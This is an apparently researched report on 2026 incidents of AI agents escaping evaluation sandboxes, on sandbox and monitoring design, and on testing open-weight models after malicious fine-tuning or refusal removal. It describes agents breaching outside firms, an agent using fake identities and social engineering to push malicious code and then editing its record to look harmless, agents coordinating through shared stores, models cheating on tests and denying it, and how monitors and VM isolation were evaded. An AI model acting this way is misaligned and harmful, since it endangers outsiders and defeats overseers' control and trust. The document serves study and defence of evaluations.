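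Irregular, the security firm whose results for GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra appear above, was the evaluation partner in several of these cases. Engadget reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each left a supposedly isolated environment because of an error by Irregular. The OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face attack.

The three developers shared a contractor, so their sandbox failures may not have been independent. Three independent failures would suggest that few developers can build a secure sandbox. If one error by the contractor affected all three developers, the incidents are weaker evidence of that, but they give more reason to worry about relying on a few specialist testers. A mistake in one firm's setup can affect several companies' models before any of them finds it.

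Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, in part because it recovered better from failed approaches. That persistence also makes an agent more likely to find a gap in the sandbox, so correct sandbox settings matter more when testing models like Kimi K3. Engadget's account concerns tests of closed models, so it is not a reason to discard Irregular's open-weight results.

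### AISI's 122 runs

On 5 August, the day before Frontier's announcement, AISI disclosed an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 runs in total, inside virtual machines that separated the agents from its other systems. It gave the agents access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

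On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Within about an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. When staff went through the records, they found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. The actions dated from 25 to 28 July. AISI gives the figures by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
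|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. AISI had never seen an agent use social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) against members of the public.

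The attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm from them. A human maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several attempts failed narrowly and that this depended on people being alert, because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped the agent.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 21% of the Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs, but these percentages are rough at best. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and acted on them, so the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. If that agent had given up early, the Mythos 5 figure might have been much lower.

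AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a badly configured prompt falsely implied that the agent could not succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so this cannot be the whole explanation. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. It cannot yet say whether or when the agent recognised that it was acting on the real world and not in a fictional scenario. AISI planned to have METR review the incident.

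AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox. This is right in the sense that the virtual machines contained the agents, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's systems. But people outside the test expect a sandbox to protect them too, and one with an open internet connection did not. In its own template for Inspect, AISI warns users against internet access, yet it routinely allowed such access on its cyber ranges. It admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as the models improved.

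### Open doors and unknown flaws

The cases involve three kinds of fault, and the damage did not depend closely on which kind it was.

| Fault | Case | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Access left open by mistake | Frontier's test of Kimi K3 | None reported |
| Access left open by mistake | Anthropic's evaluations | Three organisations breached |
| Access left open by mistake | Meta's evaluation | One firm hacked |
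| Access granted on purpose | AISI's 122 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions, no known harm |
| A flaw the tester did not know about | OpenAI's evaluation | Hugging Face breached |

A mistaken sandbox setting takes so little skill to exploit that even weak models can do it. Kimi K3 is far behind the leading closed models at building exploits, but it only had to notice that a website was reachable. A tester can find such a mistake by checking the settings before the run, without knowing anything about the model.

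Whether to deliberately give a model internet access during a test is a matter of judgement. AISI allowed it because it wanted to know what the models could do under the conditions a real attacker would have, and a test without internet access would have been less realistic. The same access is riskier with a model that invents identities and writes to strangers than with one that can only download tools, so a decision that was reasonable for one generation of models can be wrong for the next.

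Unknown flaws are the hardest to deal with, because the ability under test is the ability to find them. As models get better at breaking into networks, the same skills make them better at escaping the ones testers build. A checklist of settings would not have revealed a vulnerability that OpenAI did not know it had. The agents that exploited it ran on closed models, including one more capable than any then on sale. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by several months, so their testers have only a little warning of what to expect.

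These incidents do not show how often sandboxes fail, because organisations announce failures but seldom publish a count of tests that went as planned. AISI is an exception, reporting that agents stayed within bounds in 112 of 122 runs. Some failures may also have gone unnoticed. OpenAI learned of its sandbox failure from the victim, Anthropic's earliest failures happened about three months before it disclosed them, and AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

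Published tallies are not much help because they put a model that read some answers on GitHub next to models that broke into companies. Paganini reports that by 10 August Felony Bench, a website that keeps a running count, listed seven incidents each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta, and had also added Moonshot. Willison (2026) tags such stories "accidental-cyberattacks" on his blog. The tag fits the Hugging Face breach well but not Kimi K3, which did not attack anything.

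### What cheating does to a score

A leaky sandbox can harm outsiders, make the test result worthless, or both. Kimi K3 harmed nobody, but its result did not measure its skill at defensive security. An agent could also attack an outsider, gain nothing useful from it and then solve the task honestly, so the score would be sound despite the harm. At OpenAI, agents harmed an outside company and also undermined the evaluation by working together.

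The effect on a score is easy to see if a tester counts a run as a success whenever the agent produces the right answer. Let h be the share of runs in which the agent solves the task honestly and c the share in which it gets the answer by cheating. The reported score is then

h + c.

A tester who looks only at the final answers can see the sum but not how much of it is h. The value of h was zero on the task Frontier describes.

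AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, so as a rough estimate, its score could be wrong by up to 12.6 percentage points in either direction. Suppose it scored 50% on the same tests. If every attempt to cheat succeeded, counted as a success, and took place on a task the model could not have solved honestly, its true score would be 37.4%. If every attempt failed, and the model would have solved those tasks by following the rules, its true score would be 62.6%. The real error would probably be smaller because these are extreme assumptions.

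This estimate is less reassuring for the hardest tasks. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, and if so, the cheating will not be spread evenly. On a suite like AISI's 70 narrow tasks, with equal numbers of runs per task, 12.6% of runs is equivalent to almost nine tasks, and only eight of the tasks are expert-level. A model could therefore cheat on every run of every expert-level task and still have an overall cheating rate of 12.6%. Errors on these tasks would matter most because success on them is the result most likely to make a developer hesitate to publish weights.

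An inflated score can make a model look more dangerous than it is, which might lead a developer to withhold its weights without good reason. It can also distort comparisons, such as when one model ran in a sandbox with a gap and another did not. Paganini points out that if several models find the same shortcut undetected, a benchmark's published pass rates may reflect the testers' network settings more than the models' skill. Scores can be inflated even when the sandbox has no gap, as GLM-5.3's use of remembered code shows.

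Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. Axios reports that AISI found models often failed to admit cheating when questioned afterwards, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Testers have to examine what the agent did during the run, and records of long runs can be very large. At OpenAI, the board alone held more than 70,000 messages and files.

Using the internet during a test is arguably not always cheating. Real attackers look things up, and a model that can find a manual or download a suitable tool is more dangerous than one that can't. AISI gave its agents internet access for this reason. But a company's network has no published answers, so a model that succeeds by reading a benchmark's solutions hasn't demonstrated anything it could repeat against a real target. Cutting the connection prevents the agent from finding the answers but also removes the manuals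 and tools a real attacker would use.

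## What would make a sandbox safe enough, and what would it cost?

Security specialists disagreed about the summer's failures. Some thought the testers had set up their sandboxes badly and that careful work would fix the problem. Others thought models had become too good at breaking into systems for ordinary sandboxes to hold them, which would make safe testing far more expensive.

### Were the failures just bad configuration?

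Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the question at the end of September. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, says that he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He builds on these points:

1. OpenAI's agents had one permitted route out of their sandbox, a service that fetches software packages. By late May they had found previously unknown flaws in it and reached the open internet.
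2. An OpenAI team saw an agent posting messages in late May and did nothing. It acted in early July, when traffic from the agents crashed the service, and it then rebuilt the system without repairing another flaw that had been public for weeks.
3. The known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.
4. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did.
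5. Personal agents could pass on instructions in the same way through email, Slack or shared documents. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green says these are the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by itself: a message that hijacks an agent, and an agent that carries the message to the next one.

The shared store matters most for testers, because walling off each agent does not isolate the agents if they all use the same service. Testers therefore have to treat that service as part of the sandbox. The argument is much weaker for a test machine that shares nothing with any other. The worm is also more speculative than the rest. Green notes that OpenAI has evidence that models will pass on self-copying malicious instructions, but that nobody has seen this happen outside a laboratory.

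Rob Whiteley, chief executive of the software company Coder, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that many sandboxes are poorly built and that a properly configured one would have changed the course of the Hugging Face incident. His company sells software environments, but people without that interest have said similar things. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believed that an open-weight model from 2025, given suitable attack software, could escape in the same way and hack into most networks. Ptacek thought people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Green's account of the ignored warnings partly supports this view.

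In a test, however, researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits found that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber could repeatedly escape from an ordinary virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a separate computer. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes their conclusion that such a machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". It has too many features that an agent can attack, including harmless-looking ones such as a display.

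OpenAI then had similar results with a system it had already strengthened. It red-teamed its own research environments by having teams of agents attack them. According to the company's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escapes from virtual machines and hidden ways to communicate through shared hardware. They found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors.

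Misconfiguration explains most of the incidents, including another at OpenAI on 20 September, when a model in training used a wrong network setting to reach an outside chatbot. That happened two months after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had every reason to check its settings, so correct settings are hard to maintain. The red-teaming results suggest that even correct settings would not be enough to contain the strongest models. If Ptacek is right, testers of open-weight models also have a problem, because even old models can get out of a carelessly built sandbox.

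### What stronger isolation means

The simplest protection is to give the sandbox no outside connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this the default for cyber evaluations, except for a connection to the API of the model under test. Even narrow exceptions are risky. After July, OpenAI kept a few connections for logging, measurement and authentication, and its red-teaming agents "found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

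Someone other than the builder should check the isolation, because a builder who believes that a connection is closed has little reason to look at it again. Anthropic's July incidents came from a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, and the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, when in fact they did. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, though it does not require an independent inspector. It also wants them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

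Secrecy is one obstacle to outside inspection. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens says he understands why OpenAI might not publish a detailed description of its sandbox. But he adds that more people looking at a system find more of its problems, and that the public cannot fully verify the companies' accounts of what went wrong. An inspector bound to confidentiality would partly solve this problem, but outsiders would have to trust the inspector.

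Real passwords and access keys should stay out of the sandbox so that the agent cannot steal them. In one design that Willison describes, the agent sees only a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key when a request leaves. This protects the key, but the agent can still misuse any requests the program allows.

Testers should also keep the record of a run where the agent can't change it. OpenAI recommends storage that accepts each entry once and permits no later edits, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The concern is realistic, because an agent in AISI's incident edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. A record doesn't prevent an escape, but investigators need one to find out what happened and whether the score is valid.

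### Attempts to grade a sandbox

Whiteley complains that people use "sandboxed" for very different levels of protection. He recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring scheme from March 2026 that is still under community review. It covers seven layers: isolation from the host computer, limits on resources, access to files, access to networks, handling of credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

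| Score | What stops the agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A rule that the agent can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the agent cannot bypass from inside, but an operator can reconfigure |
| 3 | A restriction in the core of the operating system that nobody can undo during the run |
| 4 | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox |

Whiteley tried to grade the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped. He gave it about 2 for networks and 0 or 1 for credentials, but OpenAI had disclosed too little for him to score several other layers. Under the scheme, data theft counts as "addressed" when files, networks and credentials all score at least 2. OpenAI's network layer would have met that standard, yet the agents got through it. A pass mark of 2 may be reasonable for everyday software agents but looks too low for tests of hacking ability.

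The scheme has other weaknesses. Almost all its scores for 26 products were inferred from documentation, without hands-on testing, though it includes a tool for checking a sandbox directly. Whiteley also notes that no layer covers what happens after an escape, and that the logging score doesn't reflect how quickly a warning reaches a person. Even a fast warning doesn't help if nobody acts on it, as happened at OpenAI in May.

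### What the laboratories changed, and what they paid

Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its internal evaluations now run with a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run.

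Anthropic also now instructs testers to tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the latter may be false. A model that wrongly believes it is offline can mistake a real company's website for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks this may have contributed to its July incidents, along with the models' own recklessness and motivated reasoning. Testers must also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.

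OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses whether to run a model at all. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI is harder to analyse than the systems in those industries. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

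These guidelines cover training, but the later changes also affect testing. OpenAI has made large-scale red-teaming part of its safety cases for both training and testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company "should not rely on sandboxing alone" for highly capable models. OpenAI now puts restricted sandboxes inside virtual machines, on a computer cluster cut off from the internet, and monitors what the models do there.

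Some evidence suggests that the monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI ran its new monitors on the records of the Hugging Face incident, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That was an easy test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. The September escape is better evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person was looking at the alert three minutes later, but the model had already reached an outside system by then.

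These safeguards take a lot of computing power, time and staff. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in August that its higher standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It paused some training for two weeks that month and halted its most capable models for another 11 days after the September escape. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, mostly before the July incidents. A small evaluation firm cannot match this spending, but it has far fewer systems to protect.

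There is no common standard yet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an industry standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models are not among the founders.

### What a sealed test can miss

Isolation can make a model look weaker than it is. A sealed sandbox lacks the tools, manuals, live software and people that a real attacker could turn to. If a long attack depends on any of these, the agent fails the whole attack, even if it could have completed every other step.

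OpenAI's substitute for live internet access is an "offline world", a large collection of saved web pages that its models can search and browse. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company says live access is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". An agent can read manuals and documentation in the saved pages, but it can't use them to get a reply to an email or a decision on code it submits.

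If AISI had carried out its 122 runs in a sealed range with no people in it, Mythos 5 would have had no opportunity to put pressure on a software maintainer, and AISI might have concluded that the model was less dangerous than it was. The open connection produced useful information, but it did so by exposing people who had not agreed to take part.

Simulated people and companies could provide some of that information safely. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 task environments in which cheating could earn rewards, then tested it with a second model that simulated the result of every action. The trained model tended to break out of the simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies, without affecting any real system. Such a test shows what a model attempts, but it is weaker evidence of whether an attack would work, because the second model only simulates how real software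 or people would respond.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accepts this limit. He argues that safe tests cannot reproduce real systems perfectly and, after the recent failures, should not try to. He wants evaluators to disclose the limits of their results and Congress to fund secure cyber ranges. Until better ranges make sealed tests more realistic, a low score on one is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Anthropic still allows for tests that need the internet, but for its pre-release models, it first works with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

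### Why rare failures become likely

Cyber evaluations often involve thousands of runs, so a small chance of failure in each run can add up. If each run has a probability p of a containment failure, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 runs, this is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

| Chance of failure per run | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
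|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Anthropic's review, quoted by Willison, found that models had reached real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 independent runs would have a 35% chance of at least one such failure. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs affected the same organisation, and the average combines properly sealed sandboxes with ones that had an open connection.

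Runs in the same sandbox are not independent, because they share its faults. Suppose one sandbox in 100 has an open connection, and an agent in such a sandbox misuses it in one run out of 100. The average failure rate is again 1 in 10,000. A tester who does all 10,000 runs in one sandbox has only about a 1% chance of any failure, but if that sandbox is faulty, the tester can expect about 100 failures. If 10,000 testers each build their own sandbox and do one run, the chance of at least one failure goes back up to 63%.

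Counting runs without a failure is also a poor way to prove that a sandbox is safe. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, a tester would need about three million independent runs without a failure, more than 20 times as many as Anthropic reviewed. This is a good reason to attack the sandbox before the test and to ask for an argument about its design, as OpenAI's safety cases do.

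The acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the likelihood of a failure from the harm it could do, and notes that the potential harm grows as models gain abilities and access. A failure rate tolerable for a model that can only read a public website may be far too high for one that can break into company networks.

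### What changes when the tester holds the weights

An outside tester of a closed model needs a connection to the developer's servers, but a tester with the weights can copy the model, its tools and its targets onto machines and then disconnect them from the network. On Whiteley's scale, the network layer would score 4, because there is no network to misuse. CAISI already runs open-weight models on its own servers, as it did with GLM-5.2.

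A small testing firm can disconnect from the internet more easily than a large developer can. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would mean stationing research teams at the sites. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained that thousands of researchers build and change the company's training environments, which need many different resources. An evaluator with one finished model and a fixed list of tasks needs far less. The main obstacle is hardware, because a small firm will probably rent processors from a cloud provider to run a model as large as Kimi K3, and that brings a network connection back into the test.

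The tester also has to supply every safeguard. OpenAI has a central control that can halt its research models' output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. No developer can do that to a downloaded copy. A tester with the weights can build monitors that inspect the model's internal activity, as OpenAI does with its own models, but nobody will notice if the tester doesn't.

No one can make the tester follow Anthropic's rules, either. Anthropic can refuse access to a partner that won't comply, but the developer of a published model can't. Frontier, a professional firm, broke the most basic of those rules when it left GitHub open to Kimi K3. Amateurs may make worse mistakes and not report them.

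After publication, the least careful testers can therefore account for most of the risk of accidents. Suppose that 100 people each test a model 1,000 times. Ninety-nine of them have sandboxes with a failure rate of 1 in a million per test, and together they have about a 9% chance of at least one failure. The last person's sandbox has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so that person alone has a 63% chance. Improving the other 99 sandboxes would hardly change the total risk.

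Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can limit the number of test runs, choose who does them and inspect every sandbox. The most dangerous tests are therefore safest at this stage, provided the developer also keeps the weights from leaving the test machines.

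## Can a test show what others will be able to do with the weights?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test how its own versions of the model perform. But to decide whether to publish, the developer needs to know the most anyone else could do with the weights after modifying them, and no test measures that directly.

### The floor and the ceiling

In mathematical terms, the developer wants to know

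U(B) = max c(m), taken over every m in M(B).

- m is one version of the model, together with the software tools it uses.
- c(m) is how capable that version is at the task in question, for instance the share of simulated networks it can break into.
- B is an attacker's budget, which includes computing, data, skill and time as well as money.
- M(B) is the set of all versions that an attacker with that budget could make from the published weights, including the unmodified model.
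- U(B) is the capability of the best version in that set.

A tester can build and test only some of these versions, say m₁ to mₖ. The best score among them, L, cannot be higher than the best score in the whole set:

L = max(c(m₁), …, c(mₖ)) ≤ U(B).

So L is only a lower bound on what attackers could do with the weights, and the developer needs an upper bound. Suppose a developer has decided not to publish any model that could complete more than 30% of a set of attacks. If one of its test versions completes 35%, the model is over the limit, because attackers could build that version too. If the best test version completes 20%, the true maximum could be 20% or 50%. More testing can raise the lower bound but can never reduce the upper bound, which is why Krueger could tell Canadian legislators that tests can show danger but not safety. Even the lower bound is reliable only if the agent got its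 score without cheating.

The set M(B) is very large. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, formally describes an attacker who has the weights and controls the training data, the goal of the training, the procedure that adjusts the weights, the size of the adjustments and their number. With just five options for each of these five choices, there would be 5⁵ = 3,125 versions to train and test. The attacker also wants the model to remain useful, so a version that agrees to everything but can no longer write working code poses little threat. However, the tester can't tell in advance which versions will stop being useful.

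*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers modify their own models before release. It is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. It says that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". But the score of a modified model is one more value of c(m), so it can raise the lower bound but cannot set an upper one. It is a good estimate of the maximum only if the tester is at least as good at modifying the model as future attackers will be.

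### OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss

The main published attempt to estimate U(B) concerns gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

They covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they judged that gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and that a little more training would not change this. Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. It can train gpt-oss much further but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

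The team used reinforcement learning, with the same software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. The rest aimed to improve its skill in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the team trained the model to answer specialist questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a harder, professional-level set for the final test. It also blocked websites with solutions and saw no cheating through the browser.

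| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before the training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the refusals had gone | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | Level with o3 or below it on every test |
| Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Generally the most capable, by small margins | No comparison |

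OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level in both areas. It defines this level as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Since the modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, Wallace and colleagues concluded that it was also below "High". They also concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology, but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

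The comparison with other open-weight models makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the team did not fine-tune the other models. With the same fine-tuning, the others might have matched or beaten it.

### How to read the cybersecurity result

The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. One reason is that gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. The browser didn't help much either. The trained model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found useful information with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these areas, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that the extra hacking training added little.

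The team also tried other methods, such as training on successful solutions from a stronger internal model and having gpt-oss choose between several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. Several different approaches all stopped at about the same level, which is some evidence that the team was near the limit of what 2025 methods could get out of the model.

Wallace and colleagues also considered repeated attempts. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching privately for flaws in public code, they note, but needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

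In the five tests on simulated networks, four of which were easy, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Because this included o3, the tests could not show whether the modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3 or equal to it. They do show that both models lacked skills needed for a full attack without human help.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several ways in which they may have underestimated the maximum:

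- Their training data was small and patchy. It had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.
- Their tools were basic, and earlier research had shown that better software around a model can improve its hacking.
- An attacker could go further back and train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.
- The margins of error on some tests were several percentage points wide, particularly in cybersecurity.

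The small improvement could therefore mean either that gpt-oss had little hidden ability or that the training was not good enough to bring it out. The second possibility is worth taking seriously for later models, because Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score two months later through new post-training alone. An outsider would not have had Z.ai's data and staff, but a tester who fine-tuned GLM-5.2 and saw only a slight improvement would have been badly wrong to conclude that further training would add little.

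### Has anyone else done this?

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They reviewed documents for the ten most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, one per organisation. For nine of the ten families, the documents did not mention tests of modified versions. They note that developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

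Their survey ended before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the other leading open-weight models of 2026 came out. At least one developer has since taken a step in the same direction. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the latest version of the Swiss public model, the developers tested release candidates both unmodified and with refusals removed, in every scenario involving a malicious user. They also gave early access to outside specialists, including Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, which examined the model's offensive cyber abilities. Testing with refusals removed checks what a user could get that way, but it leaves out the training that Wallace and colleagues used to raise the model's skill.

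Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was one of the nine models with no reported tampering tests. In guidelines written with Concordia AI, the company now says that developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before its release, but they don't say whether anyone fine-tuned it to make it more dangerous.

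*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for any worst-case assessment of open weights to include an analysis of malicious fine-tuning. But it also states that researchers don't yet know how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

### The open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, in five areas:

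| Area | Number of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | 3 | Does filtering work equally well for every kind of harmful ability? |
| Training that resists tampering | 3 | Can training prevent a model from using harmful information it looks up? |
| Tests of modified models | 4 | Which modifications should a worst-case test include? |
| Staged release | 3 | If part of a model stays on the developer's servers, can attackers reconstruct it? |
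| Tracing models after release | 3 | Can an identifying mark in the weights survive later changes? |

The four problems in testing prevent us from using L to make a trustworthy estimate of U(B). One is coverage. Most research on tampering looks at fine-tuning, but people can also delete parts of a model, merge it with another, store its weights at lower precision or train a second model on its outputs. Protection that withstands one kind of change can fail against another. Testing every combination would cost far too much, and nobody knows which attacks a tester can safely skip.

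Researchers also lack a common way to measure the attacker's effort. Some count training steps, while others count examples, computing or money, so two results may not be comparable. Casper and colleagues point out that a model might resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but those steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle could be collecting good training data, and it is unclear how much that would slow an attacker down.

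The remaining problems are the lack of shared benchmarks and the huge number of modified models already online. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

### What removing refusals reveals

One part of the problem is easier to measure. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, provide free software that removes a model's refusals and tests it before and after. They define the "safety gap" as the difference in effective dangerous capability between the two versions, and estimate this capability as

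accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it does not refuse. The team multiplies the two because a model gives an attacker no help if it refuses every such request or has no knowledge of the subject.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They removed refusals either by fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing the weights directly, without training. Their main results are for biology, where the smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the questions correctly and the largest about 85%. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but the modified ones complied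 with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, so Meta's safety training had increased refusals without reducing the models' knowledge of biology.

Testing only the released version is misleading because refusals hide how much more dangerous the larger model is. Under the formula, at 5% compliance, the smallest model would score about 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the largest 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the two would look almost equally harmless. At 95% compliance, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81.

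Removing refusals sometimes leaves the attacker with a worse model. Fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though less so in larger models. Editing the weights directly had almost no such effect.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would still score 0.25 by guessing. Knowing facts about hacking is also very different from carrying out a 32-step attack. On a typical server with eight high-end processors, the software can remove refusals only from models of up to about 300 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than nine times as many.

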